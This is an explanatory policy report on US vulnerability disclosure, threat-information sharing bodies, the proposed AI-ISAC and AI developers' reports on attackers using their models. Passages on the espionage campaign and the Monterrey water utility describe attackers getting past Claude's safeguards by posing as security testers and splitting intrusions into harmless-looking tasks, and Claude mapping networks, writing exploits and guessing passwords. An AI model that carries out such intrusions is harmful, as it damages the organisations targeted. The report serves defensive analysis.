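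Once a flaw is public, it normally gets a numbered entry in the CVE catalogue. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity ratings to many of those entries. Gold Eagle works mainly before publication, so it need not compete with either. But both catalogues are under strain. The CVE programme nearly lost its federal funding in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants said AI was adding work at every stage. In August NIST asked for ideas on modernising its database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposing four structural changes to the wider system. If Gold Eagle speeds up the early steps, it will send these catalogues more flaws to process.

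### Knowing which few flaws to fix first

In August, Cybersecurity Dive asked specialists what Gold Eagle could usefully do. They were doubtful about most of its tasks, but thought it could help by telling people which patches matter and what to do about them.

The benefit could be large because attackers use so few flaws. Of the 442 catalogued flaws that Garrity attributes to Anthropic, attackers have exploited two. If an operator's systems contained all 442 and it had time to fix only 20, choosing at random would give it about a 9% chance of fixing at least one of the two. A list of 20 that included both would let it fix both with the same amount of work. Nobody can predict that accurately, and attackers might move on to other flaws once operators had fixed those two, but even a mediocre ranking would do much better than chance.

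Governments are well placed to make such a list because they know which industries hostile states and criminal gangs are targeting. They can also suggest other ways to protect industrial equipment that its owner can't patch. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that this guidance could especially help local governments and other small operators, which may lack the staff to work it out themselves.

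Operators also often don't know what their software contains. In 2021, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many commercial products whose makers had not documented that they used it. CISA and private companies spent months finding the affected products. A clearinghouse could warn everyone who uses a flawed component if it had a record of who they are.

Katie Moussouris, who helped coordinate the 2008 disclosure and now runs the consultancy Luta Security, doubts that one ranking can suit everyone. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she points out that at least two of the four criteria CISA gives federal agencies for ranking patches depend on the organisation. A flaw in a web server is urgent for a bank that uses the server to serve customers and trivial for a hospital that has disconnected it. Gold Eagle could still provide the information that applies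 to both, such as whether attackers have a working exploit, and let each organisation assess the rest.

CISA has been moving in this direction anyway. It now tells agencies to rank flaws by actual risk. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that CISA planned to end its weekly list of new flaws on 28 September.

The case for the other tasks is weaker. Moussouris thinks coordinating scans works only for people "inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. A second scan can also be useful. If one scan has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, two independent scans together have an 84% chance.

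Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, considers the worry about false reports "a bit outdated" because companies have become better at checking what models find. That may be true of companies like his, but it doesn't match the experience of volunteers. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, rejected more than half of the reports he assessed in November. Moussouris sees value in a body that confirms reports and merges duplicates before they reach maintainers. The body should still count the duplicates. Several groups found the October PHP flaws separately, which was a good reason to think attackers could find them too.

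### Who runs it

The administration did not say at the launch which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day. CISA wrote in August that it was helping to run it, but did not explain how it and the Treasury divide the work. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that the White House was reorganising its cyber staff in November after a change of leadership, so who runs Gold Eagle may change again.

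Choosing the Treasury makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris notes that coordinating disclosure has never been the Treasury's job, and that researchers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, sees no need for a new body and would restore CISA's staff and its partnerships with operators, many of which the Trump administration had frozen.

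The staff shortage would be a problem under any agency. Moussouris warned in August that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Moving cases to VINCE-NT gives more of that work to CISA, which has had its own cuts.

Several private bodies already do similar work. The Linux Foundation has created Akrites to coordinate disclosure for open-source software, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that such decentralised disclosure works better than a government clearinghouse, and offers Glasswing as the model. Glasswing was very successful at finding flaws, but most of those it reported to open-source maintainers still have no known patch, so its record is a poor argument against trying something else. Some of the critics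 also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Lorenc's company runs Athena, and Stamos works for Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code.

### One place to steal from

A clearinghouse can't recognise duplicates without readable descriptions of the flaws. Hashes like the ones Anthropic publishes wouldn't be enough, because two people who find the same flaw will describe it in different words and produce different hashes. So somebody has to store readable descriptions of unpatched flaws. Moussouris suggests this would attract attackers, who could hit "one bug jackpot" instead of hacking a thousand separate organisations.

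The number of flaws a thief could steal from the clearinghouse depends on how long they stay there. On average, the clearinghouse holds the number of flaws that arrive each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one stays. If 100 arrive each week and maintainers patch them in two weeks, a thief would find about 200. If patches take six months, the thief would find about 2,600. If flaws keep arriving faster than maintainers can fix them, the collection grows and a theft becomes more dangerous.

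The clearinghouse could reduce the harm from a theft by discarding each exploit once the maintainer has the full report, keeping only the name of the program and the location of the fault. Even that would be useful to a thief, since Chainguard needed little more than the word "PHP" to find one of the October flaws. But the thief would have to do some work for each flaw, which would give maintainers time to respond.

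The government has published little about how it protects the store. A CISA spokesperson did not respond when French asked about VINCE-NT's security. Moussouris recalls that CISA left keys to some of its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. In November, an intrusion or other cyber incident affected systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. Nobody has connected either episode to Gold Eagle, but both give companies reason to ask how unpatched flaws will be protected before handing them over.

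Companies may also worry that the NSA, one of the agencies involved, will keep the flaws they report and use them to break into foreign networks. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that because AI is finding so many new flaws, the government must change how it decides which ones to keep for this purpose. Barring the NSA from keeping any flaw reported to Gold Eagle would remove one reason for companies to stay away, but the government has not announced such a rule.

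### No power to make anyone patch

Gold Eagle can't order a software maker to write a patch or an operator to install one. CISA can set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix flaws, now ranging from three days for the most dangerous to 60 for minor ones, but these don't bind private companies. Gold Eagle therefore has to persuade people to report the flaws they find and to act on the information they receive.

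Reporting flaws carries legal risks. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix, because they don't know what protection they would get. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share this information from some lawsuits and antitrust claims. When Gold Eagle launched, the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. Wiley Rein suggests that contracts with participants could provide some protection instead.

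Banks may eventually feel some pressure to act on Gold Eagle's advice. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that bank supervisors could come to include it in what they expect of banks. But banks already patch fairly quickly. A water utility with one technician has no comparable supervisor, and it would need help installing the patch more than an order to do so.

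### No published results

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws. By early December, the government appeared to have published no advisory credited to Gold Eagle and no figures for its staff, its budget, the flaws it had handled or the patches it had helped produce. The launch statement mentions using "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that Gold Eagle began without new money.

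The PHP emergency in October should have been a good test of Gold Eagle. Calif had reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers four weeks after the clearinghouse launched, so it had two months to help, but no public account describes it playing a role. The visible US response came from CISA, which set a patching deadline for federal agencies, according to *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Gold Eagle may have warned operators privately, or the maintainers may never have told it about the flaws.

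It is sensible to keep individual flaws secret until they are patched, but that doesn't justify withholding the totals. Anthropic publishes its own totals, including unflattering ones, without telling attackers where to look. In July, an opinion piece in CyberScoop warned of a body that resembles a clearinghouse "but functions like a committee", and outsiders still can't tell whether that describes Gold Eagle. Moussouris had recommended measuring how many flaws get fixed, how long the patches take and how often the same bugs return, starting before the programme began. If officials didn't record those figures in the summer, they will find it hard to prove any improvement.

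## Information sharing and analysis centres and the proposed AI-ISAC

Gold Eagle handles software flaws, while warnings about attackers mostly go through older sector bodies called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). In 1998 President Bill Clinton encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up ISACs, because private companies ran most of it and the government saw little of what attackers did there. Financial companies founded one of the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Other sectors have continued to add their own. The Space ISAC dates from 2019, according to its board chair's testimony to Congress (Visner, 2026).

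Most ISACs rely on membership fees, which often rise with the size of the member. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, depended on federal funding until the US government withdrew that funding in September 2025. The MS-ISAC now charges its members too.

### One warning from a bank

In a hypothetical case, an employee at a regional bank opens an emailed invoice, and the security team later finds her computer contacting an unfamiliar network address. The team removes the malicious program before it does any damage. The criminals who sent the invoice are probably trying other banks too.

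The team first decides what to send to the ISAC. It sends the address, the fingerprint of the malicious file and the wording of the email, because these will help other banks. It leaves out the employee's name and the customer records on her computer, which wouldn't help them, and US law requires the bank to remove such personal details. The bank can also ask the centre not to name it.

Analysts at the centre then check the report. The address may belong to a cloud service that thousands of legitimate businesses use, so blocking it could cut a member off from some of its own suppliers. The analysts also look for similar reports. If two other banks have reported the same email, they can describe the whole campaign, including what the program does after it arrives and where to look for traces of it.

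Next, the analysts mark each part of the warning to show who may see it. Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The individual recipients only | The bank's name |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know (a stricter version excludes clients) | How the criminals got past the bank's email filter |
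| Green | The wider community, but not the public | The address and the file's fingerprint |
| Clear | Anyone | Advice on spotting the fake invoice |

The labels are a convention with no legal force. The main deterrent against ignoring them is that a member who does so may stop receiving sensitive information.

Members' staff get the warning by email or on a private website, and their machines can get the indicators in a standard format, so that a firewall blocks the address without anyone retyping it. Each member should also search its logs for earlier contact with the address, since the criminals may already be inside its network.

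Suppose the criminals change their address every 48 hours. The bank takes 12 hours to notice the attack and 24 to get approval from its managers and lawyers, and the centre takes six to analyse the report. The other banks can then block the address for its last six hours of use. If approval took one hour, they could block it for 29 hours. The description of the criminals' methods stays useful for longer than the address does.

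### Why members hold back, and what they receive

Reporting an attack mainly helps other members. If the bank spends $2,000 of staff time on a report that saves 200 other members $100 each, the others save $20,000 and the bank loses $2,000. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland analysed this problem with an economic model. They found that companies that share information can reach the same level of security for less money, but that each will try to free-ride on the others unless it is rewarded for contributing. The bank may also worry that news of the attack will reach its customers, its regulator or a lawyer.

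The same pattern appears in Automated Indicator Sharing, a free US government programme in which a government server exchanges indicators with participants' machines. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) still describes the programme as sharing mainly what government agencies provide. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% in two years, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

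ISACs may do better than this, since their members pay to belong and often know one another. Their exchanges are confidential, so outsiders have little direct evidence either way.

Information that does arrive can be hard to use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has described problems with the quality and timeliness of shared data and with connecting to CISA's sharing tool. Some useful details are in classified systems. CISA planned to make those details easier to release, and signed agreements with 15 threat-intelligence companies to help agencies that had trouble connecting to the tool.

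Pooling information is still worthwhile because each organisation sees only a small part of what attackers do. In 2020 Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators sold by two leading threat-intelligence companies and found very little overlap, even for attackers that both tracked. A centre that combines many sources will therefore catch more threats, but it will also have more indicators to check before telling its members what to block.

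### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the first law American lawyers consult when advising a bank on whether to share information about cyber threats. The Act protects a bank that follows its rules from liability for sharing. It also lets competing banks exchange information about an attack without breaking antitrust law, and exempts what they give the government from public-records requests. The Act covers only monitoring, defence and sharing, so a customer whose data was stolen could still sue the bank over the breach.

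The protections were due to end after about ten years, and Congress has since renewed them for only months at a time. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of the lapses:

- From 1 October to 12 November 2025, the Act was not in force. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026.
- From 31 January to 3 February 2026, it lapsed again. Congress extended it to 30 September.
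- On 2 September 2026, a stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

Sharing continued during the lapses, but observers disagree about how much it suffered. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, found that uncertainty slowed sharing in 2025. The security chief of Health-ISAC saw companies become less willing to tell the government about threats, and less information seemed to come back from the FBI, DHS and CISA. Some software companies consulted lawyers more often before sharing. Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much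 change", though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

These accounts are compatible, because established members have habits and contracts that survive a lapse, while a newcomer's lawyers have good reason to tell it to wait. The first lapse also coincided with a government shutdown, which could by itself explain why agencies sent out less. Daniel blames lower staffing and budgets for a longer decline in CISA's alerts. Nobody appears to have published a count of warnings before, during and after a lapse, so the size of the effect is unknown.

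A further problem is that the Act does not mention AI. Under the existing definitions, an AI developer that notices criminals attacking a bank can share the address they are using. It is less clear that the Act covers evidence of distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Daniel thinks the current wording could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add distillation explicitly. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) considered uncertainty about liability a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

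Long-term renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't allow it without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, his Democratic counterpart, accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November to put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill contains one. The Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

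Daniel would accept a medium-term renewal, to give Congress time to update the Act for AI. CNAS would rather make the Act's core permanent and amend it separately. CNAS's approach looks better so far. The expiry deadlines were supposed to prompt Congress to review the Act, but Congress has extended it three times without adding AI to its definitions.

### Compulsory reports in Europe

Governments can also require companies to report attacks. A 2022 US law will require infrastructure operators to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which the White House has been reviewing since 1 October 2026.

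The European Union already has such a system. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health. A power company that suffers a significant incident must send its national authority or incident-response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The company must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. Regulators can fine the most important operators €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

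Requiring companies to report reduces free riding, since the power company can't leave reporting to everyone else. But the report goes to an authority, and other companies learn from it only if the authority passes it on. NIS2 is also too slow for some indicators. In the early warning, the company mainly has to state whether it suspects a crime and whether other countries might be affected. It can leave any indicators of compromise until the 72-hour notification, by which time the criminals in the bank example would have changed their address. The company may not have to report an attack it blocks, because the attack may not count as significant.

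The directive therefore also requires member states to let companies exchange warnings voluntarily. The US arrangement, once complete, will likewise combine voluntary sharing to prevent attacks with compulsory reports to help the government understand those that succeeded.

### Talking to the government

From 2006, companies met with each other and the government to plan for cyberattacks under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which exempted these meetings from the usual rule that federal advisory groups meet in public. DHS ended the council in March 2025. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, points out that CIPAC protected joint conversations between companies and the government, while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the sharing of threat indicators (FDD, 2026). Extending the Act would therefore not replace the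 protection companies lost with the council.

CISA wanted the replacement council to have a broader scope. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, complained in February 2026 that the old council had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. Operational technology specialists had to work through the information technology group. Andersen also wanted the new council to allow smaller groups on subjects such as undersea cables.

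ANCHOR-CI is the replacement for CIPAC. In July, Fixler and Ummettala (2026) of FDD welcomed the return of formal coordination but warned that extra councils could mean duplicate meetings for companies with few staff to send. They doubt that a new structure can restore trust by itself. As of February, companies still didn't know whether ANCHOR-CI would give them the same legal protection as CIPAC. Without it, a cautious company might attend meetings but not speak.

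To make problems with AI easier to report, CISA also released a playbook in January 2025 for members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it plans with companies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how to voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply and what CISA will do with a report. For example, a hospital whose chatbot had been tricked into revealing patient records could use it to work out what to send.

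### An ISAC for AI

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed the AI-ISAC, a permanent channel for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. DHS would set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

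Seven months later, officials had not settled the AI-ISAC's basic design. Andersen told reporters in February 2026 that a draft memo with several options was circulating in the government, and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership, and didn't want to duplicate private groups. Andersen also hoped to avoid a poor design that would lead companies to create a rival. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had already agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and flaws.

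By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have launched the AI-ISAC, but other bodies had taken up parts of its work. Gold Eagle collects flaws, and on 12 November the White House task force on AI discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who think CISA's absence from the task force could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

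The IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, thinks the government doesn't need a new body for AI threats. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that others, such as phishing and customised malicious software, don't have their own ISACs. Members need a centre that assesses and ranks all the threats they face, and a sector's own centre knows best how a threat affects its members. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats and exchange warnings across sectors through the National Council of ISACs. If the government has useful intelligence about AI attacks, it can already share it through these centres.

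The IT-ISAC has a stake in whether a new centre is created, because the centre would compete with it for members and attention. But some of the evidence supports the IT-ISAC's position. One of GAO's examples is a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026. The campaign succeeded against devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. A bank or hospital would defend against such a campaign in the same way whether or not the attacker used AI, and any sector's ISAC could have explained how.

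Other attacks fit the existing centres less well. If a criminal uses one AI account to attack a bank, a hospital and a water utility, three ISACs may each receive a report of what looks like a separate incident, while the AI developer can see that all three attacks came from the same account. The National Council of ISACs might eventually connect the reports, but the developer could warn all three sectors immediately if it had a way to reach them.

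AI companies also needed to share information with each other after the July attack on Hugging Face. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. A channel between AI companies might have shortened that delay, although Hugging Face could also have called the few developers whose models were capable of the attack.

Companies that depend on the same AI supplier are all exposed to its weaknesses. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation for the government to treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading on its security. The group argues that a single attack on AI systems could spread harm across several industries.

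Much of the disagreement arises because the name "AI-ISAC" could describe two different bodies. An ISAC for AI companies would let developers warn one another about stolen models, distillation and attacks on their systems. It would be an ordinary sector centre, and the IT-ISAC's objections hardly apply to it, although AI companies could perhaps meet the same need by joining the IT-ISAC. An ISAC for every AI-related threat, open to banks, hospitals and utilities, would overlap with nearly everything the existing centres do, and would end up covering most cybercrime as criminals come to use AI routinely.

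The first body seems more useful, provided it passes warnings to the sector centres instead of recruiting their members. Nobody has tested this properly. In 2023, GAO found that CISA's plans did not include assessing whether to replace existing sharing methods with centralised or sector-specific ones, so officials designing the AI-ISAC have had little evidence on their most important choice.

The government could start with existing arrangements. In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs MS-ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments and infrastructure organisations use AI for defence. The pilot focuses more on tools than on warnings, but it gives a major developer a working relationship with an established centre. OpenAI could use that relationship to warn local governments when it sees someone using its models against them.

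## What AI developers report about attackers who use their models

A developer has to notice an attack before it can warn a local government about the attacker. The victim may see only some failed logins from an unfamiliar address, but the developer has a record of the attacker's prompts and the commands the model wrote in reply. From that record, the developer can also see when one account uses the same method against several organisations.

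AI developers sometimes have a record of an attacker's activity before the victim has anything to notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose plans, scans and break-ins covered more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A ministry that the group had listed but not yet attacked would have had no trace of the group in its own logs.

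### What a developer misses

Attackers can avoid this scrutiny by running open-weight models on their own machines, where no developer can read the prompts. They can also divide the work between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers were increasingly combining models by October 2025. In January 2026, an intruder in the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude to plan the attack and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected. Much of that analysis might have looked like ordinary office work to OpenAI. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, credits the discovery to the security firm Gambit Security, whose researchers recovered the intruder's files in late February.

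Even account records can misidentify an attacker. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole the keys that companies' software uses to access Claude, then used one of them to run attacks for about three weeks. The usage records for that key would have pointed to an innocent customer.

The developer also can't be sure how an attack ended. A model may generate a false claim that it has found a working password. If the password does work, the attacker can use it later without the model, and the developer won't see what follows.

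### An espionage campaign that used Claude

The best-known case began in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers built software that split each break-in into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually, then passed them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

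A typical break-in went like this:

1. A person chose a target, and Claude mapped its systems.
2. Claude looked for a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit. A person approved its use.
3. Claude collected passwords inside the network and tried them on other systems.
4. Claude copied databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. A person decided what to take.

In one example, the work of finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours and its human supervisor two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That estimate excludes the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built this software. He thought the campaign would have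 needed a team of about ten without Claude.

Anthropic also overstated the attack's speed at first, claiming thousands of requests per second in its shorter summary. The day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. A person still couldn't type that fast, so the correction doesn't undermine the claim that the attack was largely automated.

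The group targeted about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, government agencies and large technology companies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers, because they had to check whether the passwords it reported stealing worked and whether the information it reported as secret was already public.

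The attackers' pretence of security testing worked until their sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September. Over the next ten days, the company closed accounts as it found them, told affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also informed industry partners, and it published the report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the attack.

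Anthropic didn't say when it notified each organisation, or whether it also notified those that the attackers seemed to have failed to breach. Warning all of them would probably have been worthwhile. If four of the 30 had intruders and each of the 30 took two working days to check its network, the other 26 would have spent a total of 52 working days finding nothing. That is a small amount of work compared with the benefit of finding intruders in four networks, especially when the developer can't be sure which attacks failed.

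The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Senators Hassan and Ernst asked the national cyber director whether any attacks on government agencies or contractors had succeeded, and how the director's office would work with AI companies to limit them.

### The missing indicators

Many security specialists thought the November report had little practical use. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without indicators, other organisations couldn't tell whether they were also victims.

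Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted other details, such as sample prompts, the model's failures and how often people had to intervene. These details would have helped defenders judge which parts of the attack were new.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to make them public. SC Media added that victims may need to finish their own investigations before anyone publishes more.

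Sharing the indicators only privately made sense in September, when the attackers might still have been inside some networks, but by November there was less reason to withhold them from the public. Two-month-old addresses would probably have been useless for blocking the group, but a chemical company that hadn't received them privately could still have searched its old logs for them. The public report instead advised security teams to experiment with AI, which Anthropic sells, for detecting threats, assessing flaws and responding to incidents. This may be good advice, but it wouldn't have helped the chemical company find an intruder.

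Anthropic has since changed its practice. Its September 2026 report includes attackers' network addresses, web domains and Telegram groups for several cases. Some of that information was old by then, because the report covers activity Anthropic had disrupted as far back as December 2025. Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July, which was to take control of hotel Wi-Fi systems and use them to offer malicious software to guests.

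### Reports from Google and OpenAI

Google has an unusually broad view of attackers because it studies misuse of its Gemini models and its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. The flaw let someone who already had a user's password get past two-factor authentication. Google is confident that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, so a search of Gemini accounts alone would probably have missed the plot.

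Google told the tool's maker about the vulnerability, which may have prevented the attack. It gave its readers less to act on. It describes the attackers' techniques at length and names several malicious programs, but it doesn't name the vulnerable tool or list hostile addresses or file fingerprints.

Indicators would not always have helped. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini's ordinary internet address and receives instructions on where to tap. A company that blocked the address would also stop legitimate software from using Gemini. Google protects Android users from known versions of PROMPTSPY through security software already on their phones, so these users don't need to read the report. Few AI developers can protect victims directly in this way.

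OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), is mostly about different kinds of harm, including romance scams, other fraud and covert influence campaigns. It would be more useful to a bank's fraud team or a social media company than to a water utility. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI's introduction to the report, emphasises that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with other developers' models.

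These reports also come out slowly. On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on the last quarter of 2025, which were by then six weeks to four and a half months old. OpenAI published reports in October 2025 and February 2026, so a case it closed just after the first might not have appeared in a report for four months.

Attackers can move much faster with AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case Google published in September, in which attackers used agents to steal thousands of login details in under six hours while the software changed its network addresses without human help. The Russian group that Anthropic described had agents check whether security products could detect its malicious programs and rebuild any that were detected. Public reports help explain these methods but are too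 slow to stop such attacks, so an organisation under attack needs a direct warning.

### What developers tell one another

Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their March 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks
- attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including the attackers' technical traces
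- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum keeps these exchanges confidential and tries to make sure they comply with antitrust law. It didn't publish how many warnings members had sent or whether any had stopped an attack.

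The agreement is mainly about protecting models. If Anthropic learns that an attacker got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security tester, it can tell OpenAI, which can prepare its own models for the same trick. This helps a water utility indirectly by making AI models harder to misuse. But news that someone has broken into the utility's network fits the categories less well. The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes information sharing from incident response, which means working with the people affected to contain an attack and recover from it.

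The Forum's director told Congress in June that small water, energy and healthcare operators would be particularly vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks. His statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), says the Forum's channel complements the work of ISACs, and asks policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Yet the Forum planned to extend its sharing first to other AI companies, and to build further channels with governments and industry only "as needed". Nobody appears to have published an example of a Forum warning reaching an infrastructure operator. For now, operators seem more likely to get warnings directly from a developer, through an ISAC, or from US officials, whom Anthropic has promised early access to its reports.

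### Why developers hold details back

Customer privacy is a good reason not to publish prompts, which can contain a victim's stolen data as well as the attacker's instructions, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the address of a server that an attacker controls. When a criminal uses a stolen account, his activity may be mixed with that of the company whose key he took, and the developer has to separate the two before sharing anything. This takes time, but Anthropic did it well enough to publish indicators in 2026.

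Concern for reputation can lead developers to say too little or too much. Companies don't like to announce that their models helped spies, but a story about a dangerously capable model can also be good publicity. One consultant quoted by The Stack called Anthropic's November report "90% Flex 10% Value". Once a developer has admitted that an attack happened, listing hostile addresses hardly makes it look worse, so reputation could more easily explain why some cases go unmentioned than why published reports leave out addresses. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases, so they are not a fair sample of misuse.

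The risk of teaching attackers depends on which details developers share. The exact wording of a jailbreak could let others copy it within minutes, so it makes sense for developers to exchange such details privately. Sharing attackers' addresses carries less of this risk because the attackers already know them. A warning could still reveal that someone is watching them, which may justify a short delay while the developer traces the rest of the operation. That reason for delay ends once the developer closes their accounts, because the attackers then know they have been detected.

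The legal risks are harder to dismiss. Meserole wants clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control laws let companies share, and on when information they give to the government could become public. The 2015 law that protects the sharing of threat indicators is also due to expire on 11 December. A developer might worry that a victim would use its warning as evidence in a lawsuit. But staying silent is also legally risky, because the victim could later learn that the developer had known about the attack. These concerns justify careful wording and a lawyer's advice, but they are a poor reason not to warn a hospital about an intruder in its network.

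### Two warnings to a water utility

Details from the Monterrey case could help warn other utilities. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server running vNode, software that connects office computers to industrial equipment. Its login page required only one password. Claude researched the product, listed default passwords and others based on the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the industrial network. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reported the case to the industry.

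The table compares two invented messages that an AI developer could send if it noticed a similar attack in progress on another utility.

| | Unusable warning | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Sophisticated attackers are using AI against critical infrastructure." | "At 02:10 today, someone inside your office network began guessing passwords on your vNode login page." |
| Where to look | "Watch for unusual activity." | "Check the vNode login records since midnight for repeated failures, then for a successful login. The attempts came from the office computer named below." |
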